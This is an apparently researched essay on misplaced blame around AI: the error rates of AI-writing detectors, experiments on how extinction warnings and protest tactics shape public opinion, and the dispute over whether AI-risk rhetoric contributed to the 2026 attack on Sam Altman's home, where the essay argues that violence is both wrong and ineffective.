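False accusations of using AI are the easiest form of misplaced blame to measure, because researchers can collect texts they know a human wrote. James Zou and four colleagues at Stanford University tested seven AI detectors in 2023. The detectors rarely misjudged essays by American schoolchildren, but they wrongly attributed to AI an average of 61 percent of 91 English-test essays by Chinese speakers. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese speakers' essays, the average fell to about 12 percent.

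Detectors have improved. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several commercial products in 2025 and found that the best almost never flagged longer human-written texts as AI-generated. But even a small error rate matters when a university checks every essay. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 students used AI, and a detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest students. Nine of the 89 students it flags, about one in ten, would be innocent. With the 61 percent error rate from the Stanford test, it would wrongly flag about 550 students, nearly seven times the number it correctly caught.

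Vanderbilt University turned off its AI-writing detector in 2023, partly because a 1 percent error rate would have produced about 750 false accusations a year. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 percent of them over AI. It dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and has since stopped using its detector. A dismissal may only mean that nobody could prove the offence. Cheating is a real problem, and teachers can reasonably ask a student about an essay, but a detector's score alone does not justify punishment.

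People make these mistakes without software too. In a 2024 study by computer scientists at the University of Chicago, expert artists were good at telling human pictures from AI ones, but wrongly accused human artists more often than the best automatic detector did. Kowe Kadoma and two colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged fictional freelance writers. When participants suspected a writer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less inclined to hire that person. The researchers found only limited evidence that suspicion fell more heavily on particular demographic groups, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix describe a stronger pattern among published authors.

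### Conspiracy theories about AI executives

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law, died in November 2024. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents dispute this, and asking for further investigation is not scapegoating. But in September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Sam Altman in an interview that he thought Balaji had been murdered, and Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, soon wrote the same on social media. Many people would have taken these remarks as accusations against Altman, who denied any wrongdoing. Altman is responsible for how OpenAI uses copyrighted work, and critics can blame him for that without accusing him of a killing for which the authorities found no evidence.

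Altman is Jewish, which makes it easy to connect him with old conspiracy theories about Jewish control of money and the media. Veilleux-Lepage's warning about antisemitic narratives is therefore plausible, but it is not a measurement of how common they are. Researchers could compare the abuse that Jewish and non-Jewish executives receive for similar decisions, and check how much of it mentions religion or ancestry. Counting hostile posts about Altman would not be enough, because most of them may be about what OpenAI does.

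## Experiments on warnings and on protest tactics

Researchers have run experiments to test how warnings about AI, frightening health campaigns and violent protest affect people who read about them. Most of the experiments measured attitudes, and few included questions about violence.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the AI industry, including Luccioni and LaCroix, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation,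 or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale of how capable AI is of causing one, ratings rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the larger June experiment found no such drop. In June, every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

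This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

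### How far a single warning moves people

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that a text could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 of their 815 American participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading them, these participants were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe than they had been before. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the answers about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't.

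Participants also ranked who was most responsible in short stories about AI causing harm, and the blame they put on users and developers stayed about the same after they read the articles. So people can become more hostile to AI in general without changing their minds about which humans are at fault. The data were too weak to show whether the articles changed views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the main fear in such articles. Hou and colleagues compared each reader's answers before and after, but not with those of people who had read neutral texts, so some of the shift may come from answering similar questions twice.

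A study of a public event at Harvard in March 2026 had the same weakness. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) report their answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

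The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

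There was no control group, but a third of the audience would probably not have changed their answers within an hour without the event. Some may have found the argument convincing, while others may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent of them already agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same shift among people who would not have come.

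Experts' views changed little in a randomised test as well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read either a warning (by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or one of two other writers) or a *WIRED* article that left out existential risk. The warnings raised concern only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

### From worry to action

Opinions about AI shift more easily than opinions about what to do about it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants a message that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. Compared with a control group, belief that AI is good for the environment fell by 29 points on a scale from -100 to 100. Support for stricter regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points, from a starting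 level of 42. Although the message was about electricity, it also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do for humanity by about 10 points.

The gap between opinion and action was even wider in the survey by Battiston and colleagues in the United States, Germany and Italy. The politician's warning about job losses made people more likely to want government action, but no more willing to sign a petition. Nearly 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions, but about 3 percent did so when the survey gave them a link. When the researchers re-surveyed 2,991 respondents about two months later, the warning's effect on policy views had disappeared. An American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, so other news may have erased the effect.

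In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 warnings about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last. This method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether even the top one would lead anyone to act. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to put pressure on governments over AI, so it has good reason to want an accurate ranking.

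The results are also a year old, and most Americans in Politico's September 2026 poll took the danger of extinction seriously. People who take it seriously may still be more willing to write to a senator about the chatbots their children use than about extinction.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages did poorly partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, by avoiding the subject or clinging to what they already believe. Their test ranked messages and did not measure defensiveness, so this is an interpretation. The nuclear disarmament movement is an obvious counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public of the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. That is plausible, but it suggests that extinction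 messages did poorly more because the threat is unfamiliar than because it involves death.

For decades, health researchers have studied the related claim that a threat without a remedy leads to denial or despair. The best-known version is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to the model, a smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung first judges whether the danger is serious and personal, and ignores the message if it isn't. Otherwise, the smoker asks whether quitting would help and whether it is possible, and tries to quit if the answer to both is yes. A smoker who doubts either one is still frightened, and deals with the fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that the photograph is propaganda.

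Reviews of the evidence disagree about how far this is right. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One from 2013 supports the model: it pooled six studies and found that a threat had an effect only when people were confident that they could do something about it. The other, from 2015, pooled 127 studies and found that frightening messages generally worked, on behaviour as well as attitudes. Messages worked better when they included a remedy, but those without one still had some effect in the intended direction, and the reviewers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

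One limitation of the larger review is that its studies compared groups that had seen more and less frightening material, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones, as one of its researchers, Dolores Albarracín, explained in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Albarracín also advised against relying on fear alone, and thought that teaching people the skills to change would usually do more. A later meta-analysis, limited to behaviour, suggests that the useful part of a remedy is the information that the action works. Telling people that they can take the action made no measurable difference.

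Adding a remedy to a warning helps, but the evidence that warnings without one produce denial or despair is weak. Even the benefit of adding a remedy is hard to apply to AI. The health campaigns recommended things one person could do to become safer, such as getting vaccinated. Signing a petition makes nobody safer from a runaway AI system unless many others sign and a government then acts. None of the AI experiments above compared the same warning with and without a remedy, though this would be cheap to test. Battiston and colleagues used a pessimistic speech that promised policies to protect workers, but they had no version without the promise.

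The theory also leaves open what kind of action people take. A pamphlet that says voting is useless and sabotage works also pairs a threat with a remedy, and a reader who believed it would fit the model's description of someone dealing with the danger. Health researchers had no reason to look for this, because hardly anyone responds to a leaflet about smoking by attacking a tobacco company. Their findings are therefore evidence about apathy and denial, but very little about violence. If Veilleux-Lepage is right about closed channels, the warning to worry about is one that convinces people that the threat is real and that no lawful remedy could work.

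### What violence does to the people who use it

Experiments on protest tactics test how the public reacts when activists go further than marching. Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018) reports an experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg with 800 people recruited online. Everyone read a newspaper article about white nationalists protesting against the removal of Confederate monuments and anti-racists counter-protesting. In one version nobody was violent, and in the others the anti-racists, the white nationalists or both attacked.

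When only the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists did not hurt their standing with readers, who already thought them extremely unreasonable. If the same holds for AI, an attack on an AI company would damage the attackers' cause and could win sympathy even for a company that the public distrusts.

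Milder tactics can have a similar drawback. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague with 3,399 people, covering causes from Black Lives Matter to opposition to abortion. Inflammatory language, blocked roads and vandalism all reduced support. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma: the actions that get a movement into the news also make people dislike it.

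Riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 while pollsters happened to be asking Spaniards about the 15M movement against austerity. Support for the movement was about 12 points lower among people interviewed after the riots than among those interviewed before, though it hardly changed among core supporters. Studying reactions to real riots is more realistic than showing people an invented article, but the comparison depends on the two groups being alike in other ways.

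In parallel experiments on American citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials, participants disapproved of violent protest, but it also made a policy response more likely. This may be because officials who dislike rioters still want the violence to stop.

### When a radical flank helps moderates

The public may judge one group in a movement by comparison with another. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this on 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The group's aims also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels for cars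 and heating over 15 years to ending all use of fossil fuels within one year. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| Support for the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (0 to 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the climate experiment, willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1. The radical group lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. Support for the wider cause, such as climate policy, did not change.

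Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to a contrast effect. People who hold a rally look less extreme next to people who throw stones, so readers identify more with the people at the rally. Radical aims had almost no such effect. Going by this result, a group that peacefully demands a permanent ban on advanced AI would do little to make a group that wants licensing look moderate, but a group that smashed windows might.

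The researchers say that the design favoured this outcome. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made them easy to compare. If weeks had passed in between, participants might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones, and thought less of the moderates as a result. The groups also had different names, and nobody in the experiment was trying to make participants confuse them. Political opponents have a strong incentive to say that the moderates and the radicals are the same people, and if the public believes it, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, also notes that earlier work used neutral descriptions of activists, while real news coverage is often judgemental.

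Results from other experiments are more mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments using invented news articles about a British campaign over sustainable food at a university (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455). In the British case, the radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American case, it only lowered support for the radicals. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters but left people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than moderate protests did.

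Surveys in Britain have measured public opinion before and after real climate protests. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* finds no loss of support for climate policy across three polls of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after most of the protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion in spring 2022. In November that year, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and afterwards and found that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, but a United Nations climate summit that month may have contributed.

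The British results concern motorway blockades, which annoy people but injure hardly anyone, so they apply much better to sit-ins outside AI offices than to firebombings. Even the stone-throwing in the 2022 experiments was much less severe than trying to burn down someone's home. Peaceful critics of AI therefore cannot count on gaining from such an attack. They would be most likely to avoid harm if the public could easily tell them apart from the attacker, and most at risk if the attacker had belonged to their group or used the same arguments.

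### What averages leave out

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition, but none was about violence. The other experiments on AI warnings described above did not measure approval of violence either, though it is not difficult to measure. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories about a political assassination, included four questions on support for political violence that researchers testing AI warnings could reuse.

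Results on petitions can't substitute for the missing results on violence. In *If Abortions Aren't Safe, Neither Are You*, Kertzer, Cohen and colleagues (2025) combined a nationally representative survey with an experiment on American abortion politics, and found that people see violent tactics as fundamentally different from ordinary protest. A warning that makes people more willing to sign a petition might not change their view of arson, or might make them more opposed to it.

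Studies that add these questions would also need much bigger samples. Suppose that 2 percent of people approve of attacking AI companies and that a warning raises this to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, researchers would need about 3,800 people who saw the warning and 3,800 who did not. Hoes and Gilardi had roughly 2,700 in each group, even with all three experiments combined. Careless answers would make the rise even harder to detect.

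These experiments can't measure effects on actual violence. If one person in a million were capable of attacking an AI company, a sample of 10,800 would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and paid online survey volunteers may be less likely than average to be such people. Participants also read for only a few minutes, while someone obsessed with a danger may read about it every day for a year. If a warning made 99 readers in 100 slightly more opposed to violence and the last one much more willing to use it, the experiment could still find that the warning made people more peaceful on average.

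## The dispute over safety advocates' words

Experiments can't settle whether warnings of extinction lead to violence, so people argue from particular cases and public statements. The argument became heated in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the "doomers", people who warn that AI could end humanity, should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports his remark and a more general complaint about "incendiary rhetoric" from San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins.

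### The charge against the warnings

The charge does not depend on anyone calling for violence. A listener may come to believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, that a few well-known people are building it, and that no government will stop them. Most people accept that force is justified against someone about to kill a child if nothing else would work. The listener may conclude that it is also justified against an AI executive, and may dismiss the speaker's condemnation of violence as cowardice or public relations.

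This criticism makes a logical claim, that anyone with these beliefs ought to approve of violence, and a causal claim, that some listeners will become violent. Safety advocates have mostly answered the logical claim. Even if their answers are right, they might not reach a disturbed person who acts on a bad argument.

Some supporters of faster AI development taunt safety advocates with the claim that their beliefs logically require violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples after the attack in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person asked Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, why she didn't bomb a data centre. Others called people cowards for fearing extinction but staying peaceful. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction himself, describes this as a trap: if advocates endorse violence, the authorities must stop them, and if they reject it, everyone can ignore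 them.

### The man accused of attacking Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), describes a three-part document that police found on Daniel Moreno-Gama. In the part titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" because he was urging others to kill. Another part discussed "our impending extinction", and the last was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived. The U.S. Department of Justice adds that Moreno-Gama asked others to join him. If a court accepts the document as his, his stated reason was fear of extinction, and he was also trying to recruit people who shared that fear.

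His known contact with campaign groups was slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He held no role in the group and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI has an obvious interest in this account, though investigators can check it against the messages. The group says a moderator had begun deleting them, and it stopped the deletion because they might be evidence.

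eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and at one point wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Attack of the Fanboy, a video game site and not the strongest source, dates that message to December and says a moderator replied at once that advocating violence would get him banned. He also approached Stop AI, a smaller and more confrontational group. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the group says he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and somebody told him yes.

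Nobody knows whether the discussions on the server made him more extreme or whether he joined because he was already afraid. But the December message weakens two theories about what provoked him. Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* had put him in more danger, while Mowshowitz guessed that the trigger was Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities. The profile and the Mythos announcement both came within days of the attack. If the attacker was writing about midnight as early as December, they could only have affected the timing.

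His lawyer, who blames psychosis for the attack, told the court that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger from AI, the Associated Press (2026) reports. His parents say he had never harmed anyone and had only recently begun to have mental health problems, according to Good Morning America. The summary of The Last Invention's podcast episode *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026) blames online material about extinction for radicalising him. An interview can show what he believed, but neither he nor anyone else can reliably say what caused the attack.

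On present evidence, fear of extinction from AI probably explains why the attacker chose Altman and OpenAI, but it does not explain why he became violent when other members of the same server, who read the same warnings, did not.

### Stop AI and the group called the Zizians

PauseAI counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to break the law. PauseAI US, which Elmore runs separately, requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Its organisers check protest signs in advance, reject any with imagery such as blood, and assign someone to keep the pavement clear. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reports on a man who had rejected these limits and then also gave up on nonviolence.

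Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a 2024 post on a discussion forum, said members would block the entrances, go to trial and plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The defence relies on reasoning similar to what critics say the warnings about AI encourage, that preventing a great harm excuses a lesser wrong. But American courts generally also require that the defendant had no legal alternative and that the act could be expected to prevent the harm, and protesters usually fail on those points.

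In November 2025 Kirchner quarrelled with other members over the wording of publicity for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected leader a few weeks earlier, says that Kirchner then demanded access to its money and punched him several times when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner said the next day that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the security teams of the main AI companies. By then his flat was empty. The resulting scare kept OpenAI's staff indoors that month. Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone at an AI company.

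Kirchner fits the charge better than Moreno-Gama in one respect, since he had tried organised protest for more than a year and apparently lost faith in it. Friends said he believed superhuman AI was close and often spoke of it killing his sister. But he allegedly assaulted a fellow campaigner, in a dispute about money and control of the group. Techdirt, a technology news site, argued that the episode was a reason to rethink the language of doom. It is equally a reason to want people like Kirchner inside campaign groups, because Hall and his colleagues noticed the change in him and raised the alarm.

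The killings linked to the Zizians have much less to do with AI. The group turned against the AI safety community it came from, and in 2019 four people were arrested at a protest outside a retreat held by a related organisation. Its members combined a strict form of animal rights with a theory that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. The landlord they are accused of killing had been trying to evict members over unpaid rent, and the border guard died in a shootout after a traffic stop. Concern about AI brought the group together and may have made them used to thinking in terms of enormous stakes, but it did not determine who was killed or what the quarrels were about.

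### Whether violence could work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, answered the logical claim in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that attacking an executive, a researcher or a company cannot prevent the catastrophe, however certain the attacker is that it is coming. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. Stopping 5 percent of AI research, he argues, would not save 5 percent of people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

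Soares made the same point after the attack: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky imagines a parent who asks how sure they must be of their child's cancer diagnosis before killing puppies. No degree of certainty would help, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

Several commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought that the comparison missed how an attacker reasons. Altman has some influence on AI development, so an attacker might hope to gain time or frighten other executives. Yudkowsky's argument allows for a small delay, which would be valuable to someone who hopes for a treaty. His stronger point is that the treaty depends on public and political support, which an attack would damage. A single attack would delay a large industry very little, and the lost support could matter much more.

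He also writes that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with working police. Commenters objected that successful rebels rewrite their history, that the American revolutionaries won by force, and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. One of them cited Orazani and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, which found that reading about nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04, which could be chance. In these experiments, violent protest mainly failed to win the support that peaceful protest would have won. The commenter, who had reviewed the wider literature, was 80 percent confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40 percent confident that it backfires.

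Objecting to violence because of its results raises the question of whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism that worked. He has said he would not, and pointed to an older essay in which he argues that people too easily persuade themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, and so should keep the rule against it even when an exception looks justified. Mowshowitz says an attack would be immoral even if it were effective, and thinks advocates dwell on effectiveness because nearly everybody already agrees about the morality. Advocates need both arguments, because someone who has already decided that killing is justified will not be moved by hearing that it is wrong, and the public will reasonably distrust anyone who objects to murder only on practical grounds.

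One commenter asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act. Yudkowsky's argument implies that people should keep trying to change the law, because no private act could replace a worldwide ban. This answer is consistent, but it offers little comfort to someone who thinks only two years are left.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in *Time*

In March 2023 *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of the specialised chips and agree to stop the work from moving abroad. If intelligence reports showed that a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of chips, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk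 of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Some critics shortened this to a call for "bombing data centres", and others accused Yudkowsky of wanting to use nuclear weapons on them. He calls both quotations fabricated and says he meant that states would use conventional weapons to protect an existing ban after diplomacy had failed. The nuclear accusation did have some basis in an earlier interview, in which he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that committed both to using nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

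After the attack on Altman's home, the engineer John Alioto argued in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that the *Time* article was violent rhetoric and had helped create the situation. Shapira disagreed in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, since any strictly enforced treaty relies on the threat of force. The distinction between force used by states and by individuals is sound. Every law rests on force, and a person who wants armed police to stop bank robbers is not asking customers to shoot them. Yudkowsky argues that lawful force comes from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn in order to avoid it, while nobody can predict a stranger with a firebomb.

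The proposal may still have been unwise, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. People can reject it for that reason without accusing Yudkowsky of encouraging arson. Readers may also remember the airstrike and forget the treaty. Yudkowsky says that *Time* gave him one day to write the article, and that he named the airstrike because wars have started when governments did not take vague threats seriously. Villalobos's summary of the document in the Altman case mentions extinction and executives but no treaty or airstrike, so there is no public evidence that the article influenced the attacker.

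### Whether to withhold a true warning

Krishnan and others object to more than particular phrases. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who said that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the attacks and had to stop, without discussing whether the idea was true. Yudkowsky replies that a belief does not become false because somebody might use it to argue for violence. He also thinks it would be foolish to restrict what everyone else may discuss because of how any disturbed person might react, especially once companies have models that can find serious flaws in every major operating system.

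American law supports his position. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1969, the state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce it imminently and is likely to do so. A prediction about AI falls far short of that standard. The looser accusation is "stochastic terrorism", the idea that hostile speech about a person makes an attack likely, though nobody can predict who will carry it out. Mowshowitz quotes a writer who dismisses the term as unfalsifiable. The idea is testable in principle, because attacks should become more common where hostile speech does, but attacks over AI are too rare for the test to work.

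A speaker can be one cause of an attack without being to blame for it. *The New Yorker* did nothing wrong by publishing an accurate profile of a powerful man, even if an attacker had read it. A speaker is more responsible the more foreseeable the harm was and the more easily they could have avoided it while still making their point. By this standard, warning about AI is much easier to defend than some ways of wording the warning.

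The size of the danger also matters. As with limits on AI, warnings that lowered the chance of extinction even slightly would save far more lives on average than a rare attack would take. An attacker could use the same reasoning to justify murder, however. That reasoning supports speech only because speech can plausibly reduce the danger and murder can't, so advocates have good reason to keep explaining why violence would fail.

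Campaign leaders condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). But Mowshowitz criticised a statement by Reichstadter of Stop AI, and thought PauseAI risked inflaming matters by presenting itself as the peaceful path that prevents such attacks. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told reporters that it was wrong to blame the safety community, but that the community should work actively and continually to prevent radicalisation.

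### Warnings that come from the companies

In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman wrote that "words have power too" and called the profile "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also described fear of AI as justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He later said he regretted using the word "incendiary".

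Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asks who first raised tensions over AI. In 2014 Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malik (2026), in *Eat Your Words*, and the *New Yorker* writer Kyle Chayka also hold Altman partly responsible for the tensions.

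Platformer's more serious criticism is of what the companies do about the danger they describe. Altman asks people to work through the democratic process. Yet OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for serious harm. Lobbying is lawful, and a company may sincerely think a bill is bad. But people who hear that AI could kill everyone, that it is coming whatever happens, and that its makers are fighting the rules have more reason to think lawful action won't work than people who hear Yudkowsky ask for a treaty. This is why the extremism researchers Combs cites worry about talk of inevitability.

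This makes the companies' message look more dangerous in theory, but the cases don't confirm it. Moreno-Gama joined a campaign group's server and wrote in the campaigners' terms. He may also have absorbed what executives said, directly or through campaigners who quote them, and nobody can now separate the two influences. The companies' conduct doesn't excuse the campaigners, since both can contribute to the same despair.

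### What a speaker can choose

People who believe AI could cause extinction can choose how to say so. The evidence for these choices is thin, though stronger for some than for others.

Mowshowitz defends stating an honest estimate of the probability of catastrophe, however high, because it describes cause and effect and accuses nobody. Lowering the number would do little to answer the charge that such estimates encourage violence. A 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million deaths on average, so someone who reasons crudely from the stakes would reach the same conclusion at 10 percent as at 90. None of the experiments on warnings tested whether high and low estimates affect views on violence differently. Without such evidence, accuracy is the best guide to which number to state.

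Mowshowitz urges advocates to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if the advocates believe it. The evidence is strongest for this advice. Prosecutors say the document in the Altman case listed executives by name, and people in the survey by Clifford, Lopez and Lothamer were more willing to endorse aggression against a person they had singled out as harmful. Critics still need to say who made which decision, or nobody will be held accountable. But they lose almost nothing by writing that Altman released a model too early instead of calling him a mass murderer.

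*Deadlines.* Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about midnight, and Kirchner was exasperated by the campaign's slow pace. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Veilleux-Lepage's idea of a "tempo problem". A speaker who expects superhuman AI within three years would mislead legislators by hiding that forecast, and company leaders give similar dates. But presenting the date as the last chance to act is an avoidable mistake, because such forecasts rarely support that claim.

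PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. One of Stop AI's leaders made a similar case to Goldman for offering people nonviolent ways to act. Turner's survey indirectly supports the idea, since anger was associated with support for violence mainly among people who felt ignored. But the idea has limits. The man accused in the Altman case had access to a peaceful group for two years and took part in none of its campaigns, and Kirchner gave up despite taking part in everything.

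People also have to think an action could work. Yudkowsky describes telling the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill just as easily from another country. They later added a limit on exporting chips, and he was amazed that his words might have had an effect. Stories like this may relieve despair more than another petition would. Hall wants Stop AI to offer hope instead of only scaring people, and has suggested a general strike.

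Nobody can count the people a campaign group has talked out of violence. Groups could at least record how often members bring up violence, how moderators respond, and whether those members stay. PauseAI and Stop AI each had such an exchange with Moreno-Gama before April 2026, and no one knows how many similar exchanges ended well.

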